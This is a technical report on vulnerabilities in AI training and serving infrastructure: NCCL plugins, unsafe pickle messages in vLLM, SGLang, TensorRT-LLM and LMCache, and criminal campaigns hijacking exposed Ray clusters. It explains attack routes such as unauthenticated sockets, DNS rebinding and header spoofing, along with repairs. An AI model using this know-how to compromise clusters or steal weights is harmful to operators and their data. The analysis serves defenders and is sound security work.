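CVE-2025-4287 is a flaw in PyTorch, although its title mentions NCCL. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4287 PyTorch* (2025), it affects the Python function in PyTorch 2.6.0 that passes a reduce operation (adding up values from several GPUs) to NCCL. An attacker already on the machine can use it to cause a denial of service. Red Hat rated the severity low and identified a patch, but noted that an exploit was public. Anyone able to call that function could probably stop the training run by simpler means.

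This entry provides very little information about NCCL's own code. Even if NCCL had no CVEs, that would not be evidence of sound code, because NVIDIA lists many memory errors in its release notes as ordinary bugs.

Version 2.30.3 alone fixed a null-pointer access, several memory leaks, data corruption in one group of GPU routines, and a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It also fixed inverted logic that made NCCL select the wrong network interface, which is a concern because NCCL relies on the network for its security. The release notes describe these as faults without discussing whether an attacker could trigger them, and perhaps no outsider could have exploited any of them.

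Few people may have looked for vulnerabilities in NCCL. Hu and colleagues call its internal design "largely opaque" even though the code is open, and testing it properly takes several GPUs and preferably a fast network between nodes. NVIDIA also tells users to supply a secure network, so a researcher who reported that NCCL accepts unauthenticated connections would probably be told that the problem is out of scope, as were those who reported PyTorch's remote calls. NCCL's most obvious weakness is therefore unlikely to appear in any count of its CVEs.

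### Plugins inside the training process

Cloud companies and hardware vendors adapt NCCL through plugins. A tuner plugin chooses the algorithm for each operation, a profiler plugin records timings, a network plugin replaces the built-in transport, and an environment plugin sets parameters. Google's version of NCCL for its cloud consists of several such plugins. Google Cloud's *Collect and understand NCCL/gIB logs for troubleshooting* warns that if one fails to load, the job can slow down or hit a fatal error.

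NCCL loads plugins as native code into the worker's process. They have the same privileges as the training program, so they can read the weights, the gradients and any passwords in memory. NCCL finds plugins by file name, and AMD's manual describes it looking for a network plugin under a standard name even when the user has not asked for one. Anyone who can put a file where NCCL will find it, or change the settings that name the file, can run code in the workers that load it. TLS and firewalls would not prevent this, because the plugin runs inside the worker's process.

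The documented failures so far are accidents. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) cites production crashes caused by NVIDIA's own Inspector plugin, which had a deadlock as well as the use-after-free fixed in 2.30.3. NVIDIA promotes Inspector as light enough to leave running in production, so a bug in it can affect many jobs. The paper also cites profiler plugins that crashed on nodes with several GPUs.

Zheng's remedy, NCCLbpf, is based on eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel. Before a program runs, a verifier examines its code and rejects it unless the verifier can show that the program will finish and access only permitted memory. NCCLbpf applies this check to NCCL's tuner and profiler plugins without changing NCCL itself. The operator writes a policy in a restricted form of C, the verifier checks it in 1 to 5 milliseconds when the job loads it, and a compiler turns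 it into machine code.

In the tests, the verifier accepted seven safe programs and rejected seven unsafe ones, each with a different kind of bug. When Zheng put one of those bugs, a null-pointer error, in an ordinary plugin, it crashed the job. A verified policy added 80 to 130 nanoseconds per decision, about 0.03% of the time for a 128 MiB all-reduce on eight GPUs. For very small messages, the whole plugin framework added about 4%. Operators could replace a policy during a run without losing any of 400,000 calls. One policy raised all-reduce throughput by up to 27% by choosing rings for medium-sized messages where NCCL's default did not.

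These results are encouraging for accidental errors, but seven bad programs is a small sample, and all the GPU measurements come from a single node, so they don't show behaviour across a network. The design offers less protection against a malicious author. Zheng assumes that the platform's operators write the policies, and a deliberately bad policy that restricted NCCL to a single channel passed the verifier and cut throughput by 87–95%. That policy could not have read the model's weights, which is an improvement on a native plugin. But NCCLbpf itself includes about 2,500 lines of unverified native code. Its experimental network plugin only counts traffic on its way to NCCL's built-in transport, so a vendor that needs to drive its own network hardware would still have to ship native code.

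### How one worker stops the rest

In synchronous training, a crash in one worker's plugin stalls all the others, because no worker can take its next step until the all-reduce is complete, and the all-reduce needs a contribution from every worker. If one worker in a ring stops, the next soon has no incoming data to add to or pass on, and the stall spreads around the ring until every GPU is waiting. A tree stalls in much the same way, because a parent cannot finish its sum without data from all its children.

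According to NVIDIA, an NCCL operation that hits a network error will usually never complete, and in the default blocking mode a group might hang forever. To recover, the training program has to detect the problem, have every surviving worker abandon the group, and build a new one. PyTorch's usual time limit for NCCL operations is ten minutes. On 16,384 GPUs, a ten-minute wait wastes about 2,700 GPU-hours, in addition to the work lost since the last checkpoint.

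Network timeouts are shorter but catch only some failures. With the default settings in AMD's manual, an RDMA connection times out after about 30 seconds without a response. This timeout can miss a frozen program, because the worker's network card may still be working and its neighbours may only be waiting for permission to send. NCCL also runs monitoring threads by default, which detect when another process crashes or stops responding. These threads accept status queries only from the same machine unless the operator changes the address, which is a safer default than TCPStore's.

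Recent versions of NCCL let a program remove failed workers from a group or add new ones, and can move traffic to another network port after a fault. These features shorten an interruption once the program has decided which worker is at fault. They are less useful against an attacker who controls a worker and slows it down, because that worker slows the whole run while still sending correct numbers and reporting no errors.

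An operator would have little reason to suspect sabotage behind a single interruption, because large training runs are interrupted often, mostly for innocent reasons. Zheng cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 2.8 hours.

### Advisories for NeMo and Megatron-LM

Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's code for training language models across many GPUs, and NeMo is a broader toolkit for building and adapting models. Both rely on NCCL to move gradients, but they also handle tasks that NCCL does not, such as reading configuration files, preparing datasets and loading checkpoints. Their Python code can end up executing outside data as code, which an all-reduce cannot do.

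Several advisories for these frameworks concern malicious files. CVE-2025-23264, in Megatron-LM, lets an attacker inject code by supplying a malicious file. CVE-2025-23304 affects the part of NeMo that loads models, where hostile metadata in a model file can lead to code execution. NVIDIA published both in 2025 and released fixes. An attacker can exploit either flaw without reaching a port on the cluster, by publishing a tempting model or dataset and waiting for somebody to load it, so a firewall that blocks every incoming connection does not stop these attacks.

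CVE-2025-33243 is harder to classify. The software-security company Sonatype describes it as a NeMo flaw that could allow remote code execution "in distributed environments", and possibly information theft and data tampering. This sounds like a network flaw, in which one machine sends another something it should not run, but "remote code execution" is also a common label for malicious-file flaws, where only the file's author is remote. A distributed run could make such a file more harmful, because many workers may load the same checkpoint and run the hostile code on every node.

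What an operator should do besides installing NVIDIA's update depends on whether the attack arrives over the network or in a file. Isolating the nodes blocks network attacks from outsiders, but not from a compromised worker. If the attack arrives in a file, the operator has to control which models and datasets people load, and isolation only limits where the hostile code can send stolen data. Sonatype's description does not make clear which applies to CVE-2025-33243, so a cautious operator would both isolate the nodes and control what people load.

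## Unsafe object messages in vLLM and the engines that reused its code

An inference engine is a program that runs a trained model, taking prompts and returning text. Well-known examples are vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Large models need several GPUs both to train and to run, so these engines use much of the same communication software as training programs. vLLM can split a model across nodes by tensor or pipeline parallelism, and it uses PyTorch's distributed functions and NCCL to connect the parts.

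Many training runs also contain an inference engine. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from the score each one receives. Producing the answers is inference, so developers usually use an engine for it, and the trainer sends the engine new weights as the model improves. TensorRT-LLM has code for this kind of training. The security company Corgea cites an NVIDIA change that replaced pickle in the engine's "RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) weight handles".

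An attacker who took over such an engine could copy the weights and choose the text the model learns from. The trainer would then compute harmful gradients from the doctored answers, so the attacker would not need to forge them.

### A private address and an open port

An engine stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, in what is called the KV cache, so that it does not have to recompute them for the next token. "KV" stands for "keys" and "values", which are unrelated to the entries in TCPStore. Some deployments use one group of nodes to read prompts and another to generate answers, so the cache has to cross the network between them.

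A vLLM component called PyNcclPipe moved the cache from GPU to GPU through NCCL and sent small control messages between the CPUs as pickled Python objects. The sender put each object in a TCPStore, and the receiver took it out and unpickled it. One of these messages described the cache data about to arrive, so the receiver had to read it before the data. Anyone who could connect to the store could pose as the other node and send a malicious object.

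This is CVE-2025-47277, which has a severity score of 9.8. According to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* (2025), published on 20 May 2025, it affects vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, but only installations that use PyNcclPipe with V0, the older of vLLM's two engine cores. The score measures the harm to an exposed installation and does not account for how few installations use the component.

vLLM's developers had not meant to offer this service to strangers. Operators chose an address for it on a private network, and the documentation told them to secure that network. But TCPStore used the address only on the client side, as the place to connect to. On the server side, it listened on every interface the node had, including any public one.

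An operator who saw the default value in a configuration file would reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the port was closed to the network. vLLM's security guide for a later version lists that default as the machine's loopback address, which normally keeps out every other machine.

Three parties reported the problem independently, one of them at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. Version 0.8.5 fixed it by forcing the store to listen only on the configured interface. This stops outsiders who have no route to the private network, which is all the setting was supposed to do. The fix leaves the use of pickle in place, so a compromised worker or another tenant who can reach that network can still run code on the receiver.

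### Whose default is it?

PyTorch's developers received a private report about the listening behaviour and decided, in line with their written policy, that it was intentional. So vLLM's developers had to publish a vulnerability in their own program and work around a default they did not control.

PyTorch's design is defensible, since the code ran because vLLM unpickled data from the store, not because TCPStore executed anything itself. Listening on every interface is also useful, because workers may reach the rank 0 node through different ones. Changing the store to listen on only one could break clusters that now work.

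However, that explains the default better than it explains why the store ignores an address the program supplies. A programmer who passes a private address to a network service expects the service to listen only on that address. PyTorch could keep the old behaviour only for programs that name no address, or print a warning when it listens more widely than the caller asked. Without such a change, every project that uses TCPStore has to discover the behaviour for itself, and vLLM's developers discovered it only after they had shipped the component in several releases.

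Their workaround also covered only one store. In the later guide, they warn that vLLM's ordinary use of PyTorch can create other stores that listen on every interface, even when the engine runs on a single machine. A user without a cluster may therefore still have a port meant for cluster communication open to the network.

### One pattern in six engines

PyNcclPipe was one of several places where vLLM unpickled network messages. Elsewhere, vLLM used ZeroMQ, a library for exchanging messages between programs over ordinary network connections. ZeroMQ does not authenticate senders unless a programmer sets that up. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, though its name gives little hint that this is dangerous.

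Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, noticed this function in 2024 while examining Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo's researchers then found nearly the same combination of pickle and unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets in five other engines. They named the pattern ShadowMQ and published their findings in November 2025.

| Engine | CVE | Date | Severity score | Repair, as of November 2025 |
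|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Published 23 October 2024 | 6.3 or 9.3 | JSON in place of pickle |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Published 1 May 2025 | 8.8 | Message authentication code |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Published 6 May 2025 | 8.0 | None for V0; the newer V1 is unaffected |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Patched June 2025 | None yet | msgpack in place of pickle |
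| SGLang | None listed | – | – | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | – | – | None |

Copying explains part of the spread. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo does not trace a particular file for the other engines, and their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. Oligo first found the pattern in Llama Stack, but other developers may have written it earlier.

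A warning from vLLM to the projects that had reused its file would have been enough if the flaw had spread only by copying, but if programmers keep choosing the function independently, the warning belongs in the library. The maintainers of pyzmq have since added one to their documentation, according to Cyber Florida, a state-funded cybersecurity centre.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet and says that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. The count covers any program that uses ZeroMQ, but an open socket is dangerous in this way only if the program unpickles the data it receives. The number of exposed engines is probably much smaller, though Oligo does not give a figure.

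### What the scores assume

The vLLM flaw works in a less obvious direction than the one in PyNcclPipe. When V0 spreads a model over several nodes by tensor parallelism, the secondary nodes connect to a primary node and unpickle the messages it broadcasts, so an attacker cannot connect to a secondary node and send it a message directly. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the attacker has to take over the primary or redirect the traffic, for example by tricking machines on the local network into treating another machine as the holder of the primary's address. The score of 8.0 therefore applies to an attacker who is already nearby on the network and has some privileges.

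An earlier report seems to concern the same message queue. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) describes CVE-2024-11041, which has a score of 9.8 and was published on 20 March 2025, the same day as Huntr's reports about PyTorch and Horovod. The score is based on the assumption that any stranger on the network can attack. If both reports describe the same code, the later report's score fits better, because the receivers make the connection rather than accept one.

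A third vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-32444, deserved a high score, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18216 · Zeromq+1 · Zeromq+1* (2025) gives it the maximum of 10. It affects installations that use Mooncake, a separate system for moving the KV cache between machines. There the sockets did accept incoming connections, on all interfaces, and the program unpickled the data they received. Version 0.8.5 fixed this flaw as well.

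For Llama Stack, sources disagree about how much damage an attacker can do. Tenable's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) breaks down the lower score, which is based on an attacker who already has some privileges and can do only limited harm. Limited harm is hard to reconcile with the possibility of running code. For TensorRT-LLM, sources disagree about both the score and where the attacker must be. Oligo reports a score of 9.3 and describes sockets open to the network. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18651 · Nvidia · Nvidia Tensorrt-Llm* (2025) gives 8.8, and the CVE record, as copied by GCVE (2025), limits the attack to someone with local access to the server. An operator who relied on the CVE record might not think to check the firewall.

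### Which attackers each repair stops

Meta's developers replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that can hold numbers, text and lists but no instructions. Llama Stack 0.0.41 also checks that each value has the expected type. Modular's developers chose msgpack, which holds much the same kinds of data in a more compact binary form. After such a change, neither an outsider nor a compromised worker can run code simply by having a message decoded. An attacker can still send correctly formatted but false messages, such as fake requests, because neither format shows who wrote a message.

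NVIDIA's developers kept pickle and added a message authentication code. The sender hashes the message with a secret key to produce a short tag, then attaches the tag to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and should unpickle the message only if the two tags match. An outsider or another tenant who lacks the key cannot produce a valid tag for a message they forge or alter in transit. But a compromised worker that holds the key can sign a malicious pickle, and the receiver will run it.

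A program must check the tag before unpickling the message, because checking it afterwards gives no protection. The tag doesn't encrypt the messages, so an eavesdropper can still read them. Unless each message carries something like a counter, an attacker can also record a valid one and send it again, though this only repeats what a legitimate worker has already sent.

vLLM's developers left V0 as it was, because a repair would have meant invasive changes to code that few people still used in this way. They had already made V1 the default in version 0.8.0, before they published the flaw, so the new engine was not a response to it. Anyone who deliberately kept V0 running across several nodes got only the advice to use a secure network. OSV nevertheless lists 0.10.0 as the version with the fix, perhaps because the old code had gone by then.

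| Repair | Outsider on the internet | Tenant on the private network | Compromised worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on a private interface (vLLM 0.8.5) | Cannot connect | Can run code | Can run code |
| Message authentication code (TensorRT-LLM 0.18.2) | Cannot forge a message | Cannot forge a message | Can run code if it holds the key |
| Data-only format (Llama Stack 0.0.41) | Can send data only | Can send data only | Can send data only |
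| New engine version (vLLM V1) | Protected from the V0 flaw | Protected from the V0 flaw | Protected from the V0 flaw |

Of the first three options, only a data-only format limits a compromised worker, and only an authentication code identifies strangers on the private network. The two work well together, and performance is a poor reason to omit either. Most of the messages are small control messages, and checking an authentication tag on a few kilobytes takes microseconds, whereas a large model usually takes milliseconds to produce each token.

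Each fix also protects only the channel it is applied to. A year after the first TensorRT-LLM flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) recorded another unsafe deserialization flaw in the same engine, this time in a server that uses MPI, an older standard for passing messages between processes. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 and affects versions before 1.2.

### SGLang after ShadowMQ

The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Sarathi-Serve had none. Sarathi-Serve is a research project, and there is no public sign that Microsoft has fixed it since. SGLang matters more because its adopters, according to Oligo, include xAI, NVIDIA and several large cloud companies, and because researchers have kept finding unsafe messages in it.

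In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud-security company, reported two more flaws to the SGLang project. CVE-2026-3059 is in the part that generates images and video, and CVE-2026-3060 is in a part that splits the processing of inputs between machines. Both have a severity score of 9.8, and both let anyone who can reach a ZeroMQ port send a pickle. The image and video component ignored its address setting and always listened on every interface, much as TCPStore did. Neither feature is on when SGLang is run only for text with default settings.

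The project did not answer Stepansky or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organization that helps researchers and developers handle vulnerability reports, so a CERT/CC analyst wrote a patch. The patch made the image service listen only on the machine's internal interface by default. It also made the service try to read each message as msgpack first and, if that failed, as a pickle, so that older components could still communicate with it.

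That fallback lets anyone who can connect bypass the protection of msgpack. An attacker can send an ordinary pickle, which fails to decode as msgpack and is then passed to the pickle loader. Orca Security considered the patch acceptable as a temporary measure because the interface change kept other machines out. vLLM's V1 engine handles the same problem more safely. In its published code, the msgpack reader accepts pickled content only if the operator has turned on a setting with "insecure serialization" in its name, and otherwise stops with an error.

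SGLang's developers released version 0.5.10, which CERT/CC says addresses both flaws and a related one in a debugging script. But Orca Security had counted more than 20 places where SGLang unpickled data, in parts maintained by different people. *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), which CERT/CC published in May, describes new flaws, including one (CVE-2026-7301) in another ZeroMQ socket in the image and video component.

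CERT/CC says that this socket listens on every interface by default. The Antiproof researchers who found it say instead that the code defaults to the internal address, but that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide changes it to all interfaces. For a user who follows the guide, the socket listens on every interface either way, and changing the default in the code would not help.

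In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another vulnerability, CVE-2026-14890, in a socket used by a backup system for mixture-of-experts models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.1. CERT/CC said that SGLang's maintainers had begun to move the code to msgpack. Users could already turn off pickle for messages between processes, but it was still on by default.

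Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six further flaws. One of them, CVE-2026-15969, lets an attacker bypass another repair, SGLang's restricted pickle reader, SafeUnpickler. SafeUnpickler refused to call functions on a list of dangerous ones, but an attacker can use something the list leaves out. This approach was likely to fail because Python and its add-on packages contain a vast number of functions, and the defender has to think of every harmful one. PyTorch's restricted reader avoids this particular problem because it lists what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.

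Another of the six, CVE-2026-15978, exposes a model's weights without involving pickle. SGLang has two HTTP endpoints that let a caller make the engine set up an NCCL group and then send the model's weights to that group. If the operator has not set an API key, a stranger can use these endpoints to obtain the entire model. NCCL works as designed in this attack, though its new shared-key option might prevent the attack if the operator has turned it on.

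None of the ten flaws that CERT/CC published between May and July had a patch at the time, and the maintainers had not responded about any of them. SGLang has since reached at least version 0.5.22, and some of the newer releases may have fixed some of these flaws, but they did not remove every way for an attacker to run code. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) recorded a critical flaw in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 that lets a remote attacker make SGLang run text as Python code. Version 0.5.10 is also the release that fixed the flaws from March, so users who upgraded to get those fixes became exposed to the new flaw.

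### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

LMCache is an add-on that stores the KV cache so that engines such as vLLM can reuse it. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the engine's workers connect to it through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026 the software company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code by sending this server a single message, without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had a score of 9.8 and affected every version from 0.3.9, then a year old, to 0.5.5.

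LMCache already used msgpack, but msgpack lets programs define extra types, and LMCache's developers had defined one whose content the server unpickled. The server did this while reading the message, before checking what kind of message it was. A project can therefore use msgpack for its messages and still run a stranger's code. vLLM's V1 reader has similar extra types, so it matters that they are off by default.

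The server listens only on the machine's internal interface by default, and LMCache opens no port when it runs inside a single vLLM process. But sharing a cache between machines requires an address that other machines can reach, and the project's Kubernetes example listened on every interface. The process also ran as root in the official container images, so an attacker's code would have had full control inside the container.

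No fix was available on the day of disclosure, but one followed within ten days. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written record dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as safe. The developers removed pickle and now allow only a fixed list of data types. They also changed the example deployments to listen on the internal interface and stopped running the containers as root. These last two changes would limit the damage from another flaw of this kind.

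The record does not mention adding a login. If there is none, anyone who can reach an upgraded server's port can still send it requests, though no longer as pickles. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user had filed six other reports about LMCache, some of which alleged that strangers could read different tenants' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed the reports when The Hacker News wrote about them. If those allegations are right, removing pickle will not have solved the problem, because the attacker would be using the cache's normal functions.

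### What a firewall cannot block

vLLM's developers recommend a firewall that leaves only the port for users' prompts open to outsiders. The firewall protects against most of the flaws described here, including those in PyNcclPipe, Mooncake and LMCache. It works even if a component does not follow its address setting, and the operator does not need to know which components use pickle.

But some attacks come through the port that has to stay open. SGLang can let users attach a small program to a prompt to adjust how the model chooses its next word. The engine unpacks the program with dill, an extension of pickle, and runs whatever it contains (CVE-2026-7304, another of the May flaws). The feature is off by default, but according to Antiproof, SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving two popular models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. The web addresses that deliver the model's weights may also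 be on an open port. Setting a password should block access to them, but CERT/CC found that if the operator sets only the administrator's password, SGLang returns API keys to anyone who asks for information about the server (CVE-2026-15977).

An engine inside a reinforcement-learning run is easier to protect because only the training program sends it prompts, so the operator can close the prompt port to everything else. But the trainer still has to send it new weights, and SGLang's function for loading weights from disk can fall back on PyTorch's unrestricted pickle reader (CVE-2026-15976). A hostile weight file can therefore run code on the engine without any outside connection.

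## Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

A reinforcement-learning run needs a program to start the trainer and the inference engines, place each on a suitable machine and restart whatever fails. Many teams use Ray, an open-source system that runs Python programs across many machines. Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, the company Anyscale developed it further, and the PyTorch Foundation now hosts it. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, developers have downloaded Ray more than 237 million times and use it to process data and to train and run models, on anything from one machine to thousands.

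In a training run that uses Ray, gradients still travel through NCCL, and Ray handles control traffic. Until late 2025, Ray accepted this traffic from anyone who could connect, much as PyTorch's remote procedure call framework does. Criminals have been hijacking Ray clusters since at least late 2023.

### One port for watching and for running

A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of other nodes. The head node tracks which machines are up, what they are running and which CPUs and GPUs are free. On every node, a process called the raylet starts workers and gives them tasks. The head node also serves the dashboard, a web page that shows users the nodes, the running jobs and their logs.

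The dashboard's web server also accepts jobs. A user submits a job by sending the server a command, which the cluster runs much as if the user had typed it on the head node. The command usually starts a Python program, which then uses Ray to run functions on other nodes. Unlike PyTorch's remote calls, Ray's can include a function's code as well as its name, so the other nodes don't need the code in advance.

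Anyone who can submit a job can therefore run any code on any machine in the cluster, by design. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) of Anyscale writes that the dashboard and the job interface deliberately execute the code they receive: "That is what Ray is for." An allow-list like the one Protect AI proposed for PyTorch would be of little use here, because people submit new programs all the time. Ray can instead check who is submitting the job.

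Ray's dashboard and job submission interface share a port, so an operator who opens it to follow a run from home also exposes the job interface. Ray's default is safer than TCPStore's, since the dashboard listens only on the head node's internal interface. To view it from another machine, an operator has to either set up an encrypted tunnel or make the dashboard listen on every interface, which is easier. Saglam advises users to check for that setting in cluster configurations, container images and Kubernetes templates. Operators who copied one of these may have the setting without having chosen it.

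### The CVE that stayed open

Ray's missing authentication became public in November 2023 as CVE-2023-48022. Ray's developers fixed some related flaws but not this one, because they considered it a design decision. They intended Ray for a strictly controlled network, and their guidance stated that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." The CVE is marked as disputed, but unlike Huntr's two reports about PyTorch, it was never withdrawn, and the main vulnerability databases still list it.

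By then attackers had found the open ports. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that their company, Oligo Security, saw criminals exploiting the flaw in late 2023 and publicized the attacks in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. Oligo called ShadowRay the first known campaign against AI workloads. The attackers used their victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital money by doing large amounts of computation. They also stole passwords and copied data from running programs at organizations in several industries.

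Ray's developers responded with more detailed advice on configuration. Anyscale also offers a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the outside. There was still no patch, so no upgrade would clear a scanner's alert about the CVE, whether or not outsiders could reach the cluster. This made the alert as unhelpful as the ones about PyTorch's remote calls.

### Spreading through the scheduler

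In early November 2025 Oligo's researchers found a new campaign using the same flaw. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute it to a different group, which called itself IronErn440, and think it may have been running since September 2024.

The attackers first sent a small test job to many addresses. Any cluster that ran it contacted a server they were watching, so they learned which targets were open without examining each one. They then submitted a real job to those clusters, which could do anything other Ray programs could. It got a list of the live nodes from Ray and submitted one task pinned to each. Ordinary programs sometimes do this too, for example to copy a dataset to every node before training.

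The attackers could move from the head node to the other nodes without a second flaw or any further passwords. Firewalls inside the cluster would not have helped much, because Ray cannot work unless the nodes accept tasks from one another. All the protection was at the cluster's outer edge, and one open port was enough to get past it. Compromising a thousand nodes this way should take little longer than starting a normal job on them.

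The dashboard also keeps the output of past jobs, including error messages, so when a script failed, the attackers could read why and send a corrected version. The scripts contained long explanatory comments and pointless status messages, which Lumelsky and Elbaz take as a sign that a language model wrote them. That is plausible, and AI-assisted attacks became much more common in the autumn of 2026. But the attackers got in through a port that required no password, which they could also have done with handwritten scripts.

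The attackers then used some compromised clusters to find and attack other open dashboards. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe this as exponential growth, but they give no count of infected clusters over time. Their best evidence of scale is indirect. The attackers' account rose to first place among more than 100 in one mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds.

Removing the attackers' files barely slowed them. On 5 November, GitLab deleted the account that hosted their scripts, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours. Infected machines checked for new versions every 15 minutes, so a change to the scripts could reach all of them quickly.

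The attackers also disguised their programs as system services, scheduled them to reinstall themselves, and added their own login keys to some machines. Deleting the malicious job or closing the port does not undo any of this. An operator who finds an unknown job in the history probably has to rebuild every node and replace every password stored on the nodes.

### What they took and what they could have taken

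The attackers mainly wanted computing power. Their program counted a cluster's CPUs and GPUs and claimed about 60% of them, apparently to avoid attention. One victim's cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent, based on Oligo's two estimates. The attackers probably earned much less than that from mining on it.

The attackers were especially interested in NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which Lumelsky and Elbaz price at $3 to $4 an hour, or about $26,000 to $35,000 a year each. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed GPU use as 0% while a process occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory, so an operator relying on it would have thought the GPU was idle.

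Several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters. The attackers' scripts shut down rival mining programs and any process using more than a quarter of a CPU, which a training worker easily does. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that this often killed legitimate workloads. In a synchronous run, the loss of one worker stops all the others. The attackers also used some machines to flood other servers that may have belonged to competing mining pools with connections.

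The evidence about stolen data is more mixed. The attackers copied database passwords, including one that gave full control of a company's production database. On various machines, they could also access cloud credentials, source code, users' requests and model weights. One server was connected to a network drive holding a 240 GB archive of a company's code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers could have stolen such models, but do not show that they did. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* (2026) later said that the attackers extracted whole repositories of source code and models, which goes further than Oligo's evidence.

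A victim would still be wise to assume that files were copied, since an intruder with full control of a machine can do this and leave little trace. The same access would let someone alter a checkpoint or the training data. Oligo does not report any such tampering, and people who want to mine cryptocurrency have no reason to do it. Miners are relatively easy to notice because they use so much computing power, but an intruder who wanted only the weights could copy them once and leave, and the theft might never be noticed or reported.

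### 230,000 servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz first report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, and later say over 200,000. The data come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services, so the figure includes any public address where something that looked like a Ray dashboard responded. Some were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and record attacks. Oligo confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, and does not say how many.

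Some reports nevertheless give the figure as the number of servers the attackers took over. The Next Web says it is the number scanned during the campaign, but Oligo does not say that either. Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims.

The growth in exposed servers is also hard to measure. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that their company saw only a few thousand during its original research, but the caption of one of their charts describes the increase since then as tenfold. A tenfold increase to 200,000 would require a starting count of 20,000, while an increase from 3,000 would be closer to seventyfold. Decoys may account for some of the rise, since researchers had more reason to imitate Ray once they knew that criminals were looking for it. Ray also became more popular, so even an accurate count would not show whether operators had become more careless.

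The figure could understate the number of exposed machines, because a cluster normally has a single dashboard and one address on Shodan can therefore represent a thousand machines. Even if only 1% of the 230,000 were real clusters that accepted jobs from strangers, attackers could have targeted 2,300 clusters.

### Reaching a laptop through its browser

CVE-2025-62593 let a hostile website use a developer's browser to submit a job to Ray running on the same laptop, even though the dashboard listened only on the internal interface. Other machines could not connect to that interface, but the browser could, and it runs scripts from every website the developer visits.

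Browsers have a general defence against this, the same-origin policy, which restricts what a page from one site can do with another. The browser identifies a site mainly by its name. In a DNS rebinding attack, the browser loads a page from the attacker's site, and the attacker then changes the address behind the site's name to that of the visitor's own machine. The browser still treats it as the same site, so it lets the page's script communicate with any service listening there.

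Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking the User-Agent header, a short description that a browser sends of itself with each request. The header begins with "Mozilla" in all the common browsers, and Ray refused requests that began that way. However, the web standard allows a script to change the header. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, so a page open in either could make its requests look as if they came from an ordinary program. Chrome does not allow the change, so Saglam rules it out as a route for the attack.

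The developer only had to open a malicious page, or a legitimate one that displayed a malicious advertisement. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Ray's developers fixed it in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, by replacing the "Mozilla" check with a check of which site a request comes from.

The flaw also threatened larger clusters, because an attacker could use it against other Ray installations on the same network (SC Media, *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, 2026). An employee's browser could therefore have given an attacker a way into a cluster behind the company firewall, even if the operator had followed the advice and kept every port closed to the internet. Saglam recommends that dashboards on developers' machines listen only on the internal interface. This protects well against neighbours on an office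 network, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the browser could already reach that interface.

Version 2.52.0 blocked browser requests that create or change something, but not those that delete something. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-27482, which let a web page delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that runs models for users. The flaw has a severity score of 6.5, and the developers fixed it in version 2.54.0.

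### Three days to patch

On 17 August 2026 CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. A fix had been available for almost nine months. US federal civilian agencies had until 20 August to install it or stop using Ray. A directive allows this three-day limit for flaws that CISA considers especially risky. The deadline does not bind private companies, though The Next Web suggests that they treat it as a guide.

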